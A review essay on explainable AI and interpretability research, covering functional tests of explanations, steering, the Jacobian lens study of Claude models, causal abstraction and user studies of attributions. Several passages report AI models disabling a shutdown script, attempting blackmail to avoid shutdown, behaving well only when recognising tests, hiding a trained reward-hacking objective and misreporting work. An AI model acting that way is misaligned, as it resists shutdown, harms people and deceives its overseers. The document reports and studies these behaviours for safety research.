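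Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that explanations are means, but keeps them as a goal for XAI. He starts from the principle of rationality that we should adopt a means if and only if it furthers our end. To apply this principle to XAI, researchers need to specify the *topic* (what to explain), the *stakeholder* (who receives the explanation), the *instrument* (the XAI method) and the *goal* (why that person needs the explanation). A sensible choice of instrument depends on the other three.

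Suppose a refused applicant wants to contest the decision. They need an explanation of how their details led to the refusal, not a detailed account of the system's internal processing. But the same applicant might also be curious about machine learning and ask how the system works inside. Buchholz uses this kind of case against accounts, such as Zednik's, that derive the right explanation only from the person's role, because the applicant's role is the same for both questions while the topic differs. He also complains that European rules require transparency without stating precisely what people should be able to learn from it, which makes it impossible to judge whether an XAI method is suitable.

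Buchholz's means-end account doesn't favour functional tests over the alternatives in every case. An engineer who wants to change one intermediate step may find that a cognitive model of the system works best, and a designer who wants an applicant to understand a decision may need a cognitive model of the user. The account rules out only the idea that one kind of explanation is best for everyone. Finding out which instrument achieves a given goal still takes hard empirical work, which the account doesn't provide.

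### Predictions that could turn out wrong

In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) hold explanations to the standard of science. An explanation should make predictions that could turn out to be wrong and that differ from those of its rivals. They worry that otherwise people will accept "just so stories", which fit what we already know and can never be refuted.

They use a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a piece of evidence E:

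explanatory power = (P(H if E) − P(H if not E)) / (P(H if E) + P(H if not E))

Here P(H if E) is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence and everything we already know. The measure runs from −1 to 1. A value near −1 means the hypothesis would have explained the opposite result.

The lender's false letter blamed the refusal on two changes of job, but someone suspects that the reason was debt. Both hypotheses explain the refusal, so we need a new case to test them, such as an applicant with income 4 and no debt who also changed jobs twice. Suppose the two hypotheses are the only candidates and equally likely at first, and that this applicant has a 95% chance of approval if debt is what matters and a 5% chance if job changes are. The lender's formula scores the applicant 8, so the lender approves the application. The approval raises the probability of the debt hypothesis from 0.5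 to 0.95, whereas a refusal would have lowered it to 0.05. The debt hypothesis's explanatory power for the approval is therefore (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9, and the job hypothesis's is −0.9.

Boge and Mosig are mainly interested in what XAI can teach scientists about the world, but one of their cases concerns the reasons for an AI system's outputs. Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a network to recognise images of tissue that contained tumours, and a map highlighted the regions that mattered most. The obvious hypothesis was that the network had learned to find cancerous cells, but it might instead have been responding to bright pixels. The researchers could not tell which was right from the images alone, so they compared the map with a separate experiment in which a standard stain marked the tumours. The results fitted the tumour hypothesis, but how strongly they count against the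 brightness hypothesis depends on how often brightness and cancer occurred separately. If all the tumours were bright, a network that detects brightness would pass the same test.

In another case, from pharmacology, Feldmann and colleagues trained programs to distinguish compounds that act on two proteins in the body from compounds that act on only one of them. Feature attributions often highlighted the caffeine portion of a molecule. If the programs rely on caffeine to identify compounds that act on both proteins, they should misclassify one-protein compounds that contain it. There were few such compounds, but the programs misclassified almost all of them.

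This test is functional because it judges an explanation by what it lets researchers predict. But the prediction is about why the system gives its answers, and a hypothesis about caffeine could fail the test even if people found it easy to use.

### "Pragmatic" interpretability

Some researchers who used to pursue complete models of AI systems have moved towards functional tests. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it no longer aims to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now starts with a safety problem and picks a "proxy task", an objective test that measures progress on that problem. It tries the simplest methods first, whether or not they involve looking inside the network.

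The DeepMind team's main example is a problem Anthropic faced with its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of internal activity associated with being tested and subtracted it while the model was running, a technique called *steering*. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers did not need an account of how the whole network worked. Nanda (2025), who leads the DeepMind team, notes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering did better here than more complex methods.

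In another case, the DeepMind team investigated a model's behaviour without looking inside the model. A Gemini model solving maths problems sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that the instructions to finish the problems and to accept being shut down conflicted. After they changed the prompt to state that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

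The team had learned the value of proxy tasks from its own disappointing results. It spent much of 2024 on *sparse autoencoders*, programs that try to break a network's activity into separate, meaningful features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers measured how accurately these features could reconstruct the original activity. Their scores improved, but they didn't know what the scores implied about how well they understood the network. Proxy tasks were more informative. For example, the team had expected classifiers built from these features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders were useful for discovering things that nobody was looking for, such as a model's representation of whether it knows facts about someone. The team concluded that the method did not justify the effort the field was putting into it.

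Critics worry that this approach discourages valuable research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that research on a network's internals takes more resources but has to compete with methods that don't examine them, so projects will survive by scoring well rather than by producing understanding. Other critics object that nobody can foresee the uses of the most important discoveries. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It suggests giving such work a fixed period, then checking whether it helps with any proxy task.

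### High scores without understanding

The DeepMind team itself warns against trusting proxy tasks too much. A program that detects lies only when a language model writes something like "I should lie now" might get a perfect score in a test and miss every lie that matters. Similarly, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights punctuation when the AI's answer is wrong, which would pass an application-grounded test without being faithful.

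A supporter of the functional criterion can reply that the highlighting works well as a warning, but would fail if researchers asked people to predict what the system does with a changed input. Passing one test only shows that an explanation is good for one purpose, so showing that it is good for others requires more tests. The DeepMind team thinks proxy tasks can test understanding too. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to discover it.

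The problem of transfer is harder to answer. Boge and Mosig illustrate it with the history of scurvy. In the 18th century, the naval surgeon James Lind demonstrated that lemons cured the disease, in what may have been the first controlled trial. By a functional criterion, "lemons cure scurvy" was an excellent explanation of why some sailors recovered. But the remedy kept failing for more than a century. People boiled the juice to preserve it, stored it in copper or used West Indian limes, without knowing that any of this mattered. They could explain the failures only after the discovery of vitamin C, which also allowed manufacturers to produce the cure cheaply.

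Doshi-Velez and Kim think we need explanations when we can't list everything we want from a system. If a bank could list every way its program might treat people unfairly, it could test for each one directly and wouldn't need an explanation. But when we can't make such a list, we also can't list all the tasks on which to test the explanations.

In *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues suggest aiming for a scientific theory of an AI system that people can use to answer many questions, instead of a separate explanation for each. They draw on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that a good theory must fit everything observable but need not be true about what can't be observed. By that standard, either of the lender's two possible programs is a good enough theory for someone who sees only its decisions, but an engineer who can observe the computation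 needs the program that matches it.

### A dispute about means

Schuster and Boge (2025) hold that a trustworthy explanation must reflect the processes behind the system's predictions, which sounds like the opposite of a functional criterion. Budding and Zednik have functional reasons for wanting cognitive models of an AI system, even though their proposal also sounds opposed to such a criterion. They want these models because they let people predict and control the system. If a simpler method did this equally well, their argument from trust would support it just as much.

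Budding and Zednik disagree with the pragmatists partly about means. They expect that matching a network's intermediate steps is the best way to predict its behavior broadly and control it precisely, while the DeepMind team expects more from partial knowledge and simple methods. Experiments can settle which approach works better, at least for a given system and task.

Functional tests can even reward what is distinctive about a cognitive model. Forward simulation can't distinguish the lender's two programs, but a test can if people have to predict the effect of changing an intermediate step. A functional criterion that includes such interventions nearly requires a correct model of the system.

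Some disagreement would remain. A scientist may want to know which program is running even if nobody plans to change it, and a refused applicant may want to understand the decision even if they never apply again. A strict supporter of the functional criterion must either say that these wishes are irrelevant to how good an explanation is or find some use that the scientist and the applicant could make of the answer.

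## Do internal models of AI systems support prediction and control?

Budding and Zednik expect a cognitive model of an AI system to let people predict and control what the system does. They gave two modest examples, a network that adds three numbers and one component of next-word prediction. Researchers have since tried similar interventions on commercial language models.

The fullest attempt so far is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models. In 2025, Anthropic had traced individual computations using "attribution graphs", circuit diagrams that show which internal features caused one output in one context. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) mentions one finding from that work, that a language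 model's description of how it had done a sum had little to do with how it had actually done it. But a graph for one sum doesn't show what the same internal activity would do in other contexts, and Gurnee and colleagues were looking for something more general.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

The researchers started from *global workspace theory*, a theory of consciousness in the human brain. It holds that specialised circuits do most of the brain's work without our awareness. When information enters a shared store that many circuits can read, we become aware of it, in the sense that we can report it and reason with it. The researchers wanted to know whether language models have a similar store, a description of which would be part of a cognitive model of the system. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

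To look for it, they built a tool called the Jacobian lens. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position in the text it keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. The lens converts the list at a middle layer into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is:

token scores = U × J × h

Here h is the list of numbers, U is the model's own conversion from the last layer to tokens, and J is the effect of a small change in h on the last layer, averaged over 1,000 texts and all later positions in each text. A high score for a token means that h generally makes the model more likely to output that token at some point, even if not next. Each token has its own *direction*, a pattern of activity across many units.

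When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" at middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant". If h contained 5 units of the spider direction and 1 of the ant direction before the swap, it would contain 1 and 5 afterwards, with everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

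They repeated this with 50 questions that require an unspoken intermediate step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Each success shows prediction as well as control, because the researchers knew in advance which wrong answer to expect.

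Swapping the intermediate concepts started to work about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the spider direction doesn't simply contain a bit of "8", because then both swaps should start to work at the same layers.

Another possibility is that any representation of a spider would have worked equally well. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging the model's activity over prompts that imply the concept. They split this second representation into the part that lens directions can express, which accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the lens part produced the intended answer on 61% of 90 questions, and swapping the remainder did so on 28%. When they also held the concept's lens directions at their original values, the remainder's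 success rate fell to 6%.

The results were weaker when the same swap had to work for many kinds of question. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent as intended. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the intended answer, rising to 101 when the swaps were made at double strength. In most failures, the lens had barely detected the original concept, so researchers can partly predict which swaps will work.

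### Information that the model has but doesn't use

Finding a concept with the lens does not show that the model is using it. In one experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, then swapped the concept of the passage's language for another inside the model while it processed a question. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, even though the lens had shown the language about equally often for each task.

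Line breaks provide another example. The model can continue a text while breaking lines at roughly the right column, so it must track line length. As it does so, no numbers appear in the lens, and swapping lengths in the forties for lengths in the sixties doesn't move the line break. When the model is asked how long a line is, numbers do appear in the lens, and the same swap changes its answer from "46" to "65".

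Someone who knows this can expect editing the shared store to change the model's answers to questions but not its routine writing. That is more informative than a list of the concepts in the network.

### Did the theory of consciousness help?

Nanda, who wrote one of the commentaries that Anthropic invited, thinks the central finding follows from ordinary reasoning about programs. A model that works out (3 + 4) × 2 without writing anything down has to keep the 7 somewhere until later layers can use it. If many circuits produce or read the same concept, representing it the same way each time is efficient, much as programmers agree on a standard format for data. A concept that only one circuit reads doesn't need the standard format. Nanda's account explains the spider and France results, and probably the line breaks too, without mentioning consciousness.

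The borrowed theory did suggest some experiments that Nanda's account would not have. People can hold one thing in mind while doing another, so Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. It copied the sentence, and the lens showed "orange". When they told models to ignore a topic, the topic appeared less often than when they told models to think about it, but more often than when they didn't mention it. These results surprised Nanda, who has no good mechanistic explanation for them.

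The theory also predicts "ignition", meaning that information enters the store all at once or not at all. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, suggested testing this with stimuli of varying strength. In a similar test, Gurnee and colleagues mixed the inputs for two countries in different proportions. Activity in the early layers changed smoothly with the mixture, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, it settled close to the pattern for one country or the other. This sharp switch fits the theory, but it occurred in the activity as a whole, not just in the lens directions. Janiak and colleagues had also found sharp boundaries in middle layers using a different method.

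The theory also predicted that the store would have a limited capacity. As the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the lens at any time. However, any store has some limit, and the theory did not predict what this one would be.

The most useful prediction was that, if the model reasons with representations of things it could say, changing what it would say when asked to reflect should also change how it behaves when nobody asks. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 mid-task with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained it only on good answers to them. They tested it, without any such question, on cases where a coding agent had invented a bug and had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection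 raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but didn't change the untrained model's. In a second test, where the model had hidden instructions to deceive, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing such directions raised it only to 0.23. Nanda likes the technique but thinks various other theories could have inspired it.

Global workspace theory was therefore a productive source of experiments. But the results can be stated as a causal description of which representations the model stores and what reads them, and the parts of the theory that go furthest beyond that description have the least support. In another commentary, Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for a set of representations with special uses, but only suggestive evidence that they form a single store with shared mechanisms. The lens selects directions by their effect on later words, so it could be collecting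 influential representations that have little else in common. The full theory also requires separate modules that the store connects, and Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found any.

### A replication with mixed results

Nanda and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model with public weights. They confirmed what he regards as the core claims, including that swaps have some effect on what the model reports and on its answers in other languages. They could not replicate the results for poetry and arithmetic. He says this could be due to their own errors or to the weaker model.

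On the factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer directly always worked better, so the test couldn't show that the model had gone through the intermediate step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. The directions for "France" and "Paris" may be so closely related that changing one also changes the other.

The group also made its own preliminary discovery. On ambiguous sentences, the lens often showed Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". When the researchers pushed the model's activity away from these phrases, the model recognised puns less often, for example answering "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with nutritional information. Only removing the phrases' directions had little effect, and Nanda warns that it's hard to rule out that pushing simply disrupts the model.

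### One network, several algorithms

An explanation that reproduces a network's behaviour and correctly predicts the effect of every swap may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that one such part could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the causal tests for the same network, and a single algorithm could match different places in it.

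The lender's two programs show how this can happen. The second program subtracts debt from income, and changing that difference from 1 to 3 gave the refused applicant a score of 3. The first program only multiplies each input by its weight and adds the products, so it seemed to have no such difference to change.

But a researcher could claim that the first program stores the difference across two of its products, 8 for income and −9 for debt, because 8/2 − 9/3 = 1. To set this "difference" to 3 without changing the debt, they would replace the 8 with 12, since 12/2 − 9/3 = 3. The score becomes 12 − 9 + 0 = 3, the same as in the second program. This method works for every applicant and every new value. The swap test distinguishes the two programs only if we require the difference to be stored in one place.

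An engineer who is wrong about which algorithm a program uses may look for steps that aren't there. Suppose the bank decides that the second program subtracts debt one time too many. Deleting the extra subtraction raises the refused applicant's score from −1 to 2. The first program has no extra subtraction to delete, so the engineer would have to change the weight on debt from −3 to −2.

We could insist on one place per value for the lender, but we rarely can for a neural network, which usually spreads information over many units. Researchers therefore need a rule, or *map*, for translating the network's activity into the values of their hypothesis. Most use linear maps, which add up the activities with fixed weights, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any map is allowed,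 then under reasonable assumptions every neural network matches every algorithm, so passing the test would be uninformative. More complex maps also tend to fit better, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept. Requiring a linear map excludes the extreme cases but doesn't guarantee a unique answer, since the recipe for the lender was also linear.

The Jacobian lens is less vulnerable to this objection than many methods. Gurnee and colleagues calculated its directions from a general collection of texts instead of fitting them to make the swaps succeed, so the swaps could easily have failed. But they mostly found which intermediate values the model stores. Nanda points out that the lens shows little about how the model computes them, and different algorithms could produce the same intermediate values.

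### An old problem about brains

Cognitive scientists have faced the same difficulty. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces it to early attempts to define what it takes for a system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam and others suggested that a system carries out a computation if its physical states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the changes match. But almost any system meets this condition. For example, if we label the successive temperatures of a cooling cup of tea "2 + 3" and "5", the tea counts as having done addition.

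David Chalmers proposed the stricter condition that the system's parts must have the same causal relationships as the parts of the computation. Geiger and colleagues develop this idea using causal abstraction, which also requires the system and the computation to respond to interventions in corresponding ways. The tea fails this test because nobody can change the 3 to a 4 and get 6. But the choice of map remains a problem. Geiger and colleagues describe a small logic circuit that can be translated exactly into one with different intermediate steps, if we count some complicated combinations of changes as single interventions. They think the best way to explore such questions is to ask what a proposed description predicts and how well it generalises.

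Many philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued that scientists who could record and alter everything in a brain would still be far from explaining thought. Researchers who study neural networks are now roughly in this position, and they can't determine which algorithm correctly describes a network from better measurements alone.

This is less of a problem for Budding and Zednik's argument from trust than for the idea that a network has one correct cognitive model. If two models agree about every output and every intervention that anyone will make, either is good enough for prediction and control. But we can't be sure that they'll agree about an intervention nobody has tried.

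### Is the search for mechanisms misguided?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should invest much less in looking for mechanisms. They compare AI models to the weather, another complex system, which meteorologists forecast without tracking molecules. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up less than a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If something so short captured the model's behaviour, they say, the model could probably be far smaller too. A short explanation will leave out unusual cases, where the risks often are.

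Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2021, researchers found what looked like a clear pattern in the sentences that activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different set of texts. In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent months identifying the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that seemed to be involved in one task. Those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Some of their other examples are less relevant. For example, some saliency maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. This is a serious objection to those maps, but saliency maps don't describe mechanisms.

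Sparse autoencoders are a more direct test. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline when DeepMind used them to detect harmful intent in users' messages. This isn't very surprising, because researchers who already know what they're looking for can train a small classifier on labelled examples, whereas an autoencoder has to divide up all of the network's activity without information about which distinctions will matter. Autoencoders should have more of an advantage when nobody knows what to look for, but other tools can also be used then. In a comparison that Nanda discusses, an automated auditor did moderately better with the Jacobian lens than with sparse autoencoders in some settings, but the lens did much worse at revealing certain problems, including reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

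The Jacobian lens is also some evidence that the search can be useful. In one case, an auditor gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up research progress instead. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had classified the results as an attempt to manipulate it. Nanda says he wouldn't have thought of this explanation.

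In another test, the lens detected a secret objective. Researchers had trained a model to exploit biases in the programs that score its answers, and to hide this from users. The lens showed "reward" or "bias" even on unrelated requests such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never for a comparison model without the objective. An older, simpler tool, which converts the middle layers directly to tokens the way the model converts its final layer, found neither word. But training a model to have a secret objective may leave unusually obvious traces.

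Nanda replies to critics of such tools that they can be useful without being reliable. He expects the lens to miss important things and raise false alarms, and thinks it is better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. But several unreliable methods can be used to check one another, and they'll matter more if future models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

The two sides disagree less than the article's title suggests. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend *representation engineering*, a method Hendrycks helped develop that identifies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons. The Jacobian lens also works with such patterns, and Gurnee and colleagues began with what the model can report, which is a property of its overall behaviour. Nanda's team has given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. The best recent results therefore support studying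 a model's internals, but not the hope of explaining every part.

### From narrow behaviours to whole systems

For narrow behaviours, researchers can find an intermediate step in a model's computation, replace it and correctly predict the new answer more often than not. They have done this in large commercial models, with controls that rule out several simpler explanations.

Predictions about a whole system are much rougher. Gurnee and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks after removing the ten strongest lens directions at every position in the text, except those for words the model was about to say. With the most extensive removal, it answered almost none of the multi-step questions correctly, and it became worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at translation and writing sonnets. It classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. As the researchers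 had expected, flexible reasoning suffered more than routine processing. But they concede that they can't tell in advance whether a given task will depend on the store, and they don't know what causes information to enter it.

Control over complex behaviour has also been partial. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as a company's assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7%. They concluded that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Nanda is more cautious, because removing these directions also makes the model less likely to *write* that it is being tested, and what it writes affects what it does next.

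Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the lens's output would be enough to detect a dangerous model. A harmful behaviour that training had made routine might bypass the shared store, as line-breaking does, and the lens might show nothing unusual.

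## Do technical scores match what people learn about a model?

Experiments with people take time and money, so researchers often evaluate explanations with scores that a computer can calculate, such as the deletion test. Studies that measured both these scores and what people learn from an explanation suggest that some of the most common scores poorly reflect that learning, though the reason is less clear. If the scores reflected it well, user studies and cognitive models of the user would matter less.

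Suppose a technical score rates the refused applicant's attributions highly, yet the applicant predicts the lender's other decisions badly. Any of these could be the cause:

- The score is bad. For example, it might reward attributions that match bankers' ideas of what should matter, whatever the lender's formula does.
- The explanation is bad, because it is false or leaves out something the applicant needs.
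- The explanation is good but the applicant misuses it, perhaps by overlooking the minus sign on debt.

Researchers can't tell which it is from a mismatch alone. They need further evidence, such as results from a system whose workings they already know, or a proof about what any reader could infer from the explanation.

### Boxes around the object

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 laypeople photographs with an image classifier's label and confidence, and asked them to decide whether each label was correct. Half judged photographs of everyday things and half judged dog breeds. Some groups also saw a saliency map made by Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation. Another group saw a map from a program that highlights the main object in any picture without using the classifier.

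On everyday photographs, people were right 72.4% of the time without a map, 72.6% and 73.9% with the two kinds of saliency map, and 72.1% with the map that did not depend on the classifier. So people gained little from any information the saliency maps gave about this particular classifier.

The researchers then compared people's accuracy with three technical scores, all based on boxes that people had drawn around the object. In one of these, the "pointing game", a saliency map passes if its brightest point falls inside the box. The scores' correlations with people's accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on everyday photographs. They were between −0.12 and 0.07, close to no relationship, for Grad-CAM on dogs and for the other method on both sets.

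A separate reason to blame the scores is that a network may not use the features that people would use, as *AttributionLab* (2023) points out. In the apocryphal story of a network that detected tanks by the weather in the photos, a map that wrongly highlighted the tank would pass the pointing game, and a faithful map would fail.

The low correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Nguyen and colleagues calculated them only for photographs the classifier labelled correctly, so the correlations concern how often people accepted a correct label, not how often they caught a mistake. Each person judged 30 of 450 photographs, so only about two people saw each photograph with a given kind of map. With so few answers per photograph, even a good score would correlate weakly with people's accuracy.

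The study also cannot show whether the maps were bad or people misused good ones, because nobody knew what the classifier had relied on. If laypeople were misreading the maps, experts should have done better. Five machine-learning researchers who used Grad-CAM were right 68% of the time, but this sample is too small to settle the question.

### Wolves, leaves and foxes

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could learn to predict a classifier's answers. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of 723 who passed their checks. Participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, a map for each. They then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without maps, which could have given the answers away. Participants repeated this procedure twice.

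The first of three classifiers told huskies from wolves using the background, such as snow or grass. The second distinguished two families of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third often confused two species of fox. The husky-wolf and fox classifiers each got half of their answers wrong, so participants couldn't do well just by naming the animal.

The researchers measured the usefulness of a method by dividing people's accuracy after training with its maps by their accuracy after training without maps. A value of 1 means that the maps made no difference:

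| Maps | Husky or wolf | Leaf family | Fox species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

By the last round with huskies and wolves, people who had trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted 84% of the classifier's answers, against 63% for people who had trained without maps. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly with huskies and wolves, while SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient helped significantly with leaves. Overall, differences between groups accounted for about 9% of the variation in people's scores for huskies and wolves, and 4% for leaves. None of the methods helped with the foxes,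 which agrees with an earlier study of the same large collection of photographs (Shen and Huang, 2020).

Colin and colleagues compared these results with three measures of faithfulness, including the deletion test, and none predicted usefulness. If anything, the maps that scored best on deletion were less useful. But only twelve of the comparisons (six methods on two tasks) come from tasks where maps helped at all, so this trend could easily be due to chance.

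The researchers think the maps failed on foxes because they show which parts of an image the classifier relies on, but not which features of those parts matter. Both species have ears, and a map that highlights the ears does not show which ear shape the classifier associates with each species. To test this idea, they used a program that approximates human judgements of similarity to measure how alike the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. The maps tended to be less useful when the regions looked more alike. Using the published values, I calculated a correlation of about −0.75 across all eighteen combinations of method and task.

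They suggest that maps stop being useful altogether once the highlighted regions become too similar. But in their own data, the regions that Integrated Gradients highlighted for leaves looked more alike than those in any of the fox maps, and the leaf maps still helped.

On this account, the fox maps could be faithful and still lack the information people needed. The plain gradient may be a different case. It was among the least useful methods for huskies and wolves but among the most useful for leaves. The researchers suspect that its maps were accurate but speckled, so people could follow the fine veins of a leaf but couldn't see that a whole snowy background mattered. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many slightly altered copies of a picture, worked on both tasks. This suggests that the plain gradient's problem was presentation, but averaging also changes what a map contains, so the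 experiment can't show whether presentation or content made the difference.

### What attributions leave out about nearby inputs

A theorem can rule out misuse by showing that even a perfect reader would fail. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a network, and an applicant with savings of 2 asks whether saving more would help. The network still adds up separate contributions from income, debt and savings. Here are two possible versions:

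- In version A, each unit of savings adds 1 to the score, so savings of 2 contribute 2.
- In version B, the first unit adds 3 and every unit after that subtracts 1, so savings of 2 contribute 3 − 1 = 2.

Compared with a baseline of no savings, savings get an attribution of +2 in both versions. But one more unit of savings would raise the score by 1 in version A and lower it by 1 in version B. The applicant can't tell from the attribution which version the lender uses.

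In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this problem affects every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the system's output and its average output on the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever a system only adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. In the example, linearity lets us look at savings alone, and completeness then fixes the attribution at 2 − 0 = 2. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most popular methods, have both properties.

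The theorem concerns any two ways in which an output could respond to changes in a feature near its current value, such as rising and falling. For every possible attribution, some system responds in the first way and another in the second. So whatever rule a reader uses to decide from the attributions that the output falls,

lowest chance of saying "falls" when it does ≤ highest chance of saying "falls" when it rises

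The left side is the minimum over all systems whose output falls, and the right side is the maximum over all systems whose output rises. Someone who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets 0.5 on both sides, so in the worst case using the attributions is no better than guessing.

The proof assumes that the feature can take a range of values around its current one, and that the baseline includes some values outside the range the reader is asking about. It also assumes that the system could be any of a rich set of functions, including ones made of straight pieces joined at bends, like version B. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this second assumption. The original lender does not, because anyone who knows that its formula is linear can recover the weights from the attributions. The theorem also doesn't cover the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. The gradient correctly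 describes very small changes but can mislead about larger ones.

Trained networks might avoid the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They tried to infer from attributions whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, including LIME and the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

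No people took part, so misreading cannot explain the result. The attributions accurately described the distance from a baseline, and a test of faithfulness to that distance could give them a perfect score. Completeness also let participants in the CoAX study work out the AI's current answer by adding up the bars, but the total doesn't show how that answer would change if the inputs changed slightly.

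The researchers' alternative is to change the inputs and see how the output changes, which can take many attempts. In one of their examples, with ten features and a limit on how steeply the output can change, detecting a small effect with over 90% probability takes about 20,000 attempts. A few attempts may be enough to answer a single question about savings, as when a lender lets applicants test changes to their applications.

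According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. Suppose salary and income tax are almost interchangeable as predictors of repayment. One training run may produce a network that relies on salary, and another may produce an equally accurate network that relies on tax. A ranking that stays the same for both networks must be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two features unordered.

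### A correct explanation that people didn't use

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. The model was a linear formula for predicting the price of New York apartments. Some participants saw the whole formula, so their explanation of the model was completely accurate, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions almost always predicted the same rounded price.

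In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict before seeing its answer. People who saw the two-feature formula made the smallest errors, as the researchers had expected. But people who saw the eight-feature formula made larger errors than people who saw no formula.

The researchers also included apartments that the model was bound to overprice. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. One invented apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, so the bathrooms added $1,050,000 to the price and the floor area added only $726,000. People who could see the formula had the information they needed to spot the mistake, but in the first two experiments they stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't see the formula. Using two features instead of eight made no clear difference to this.

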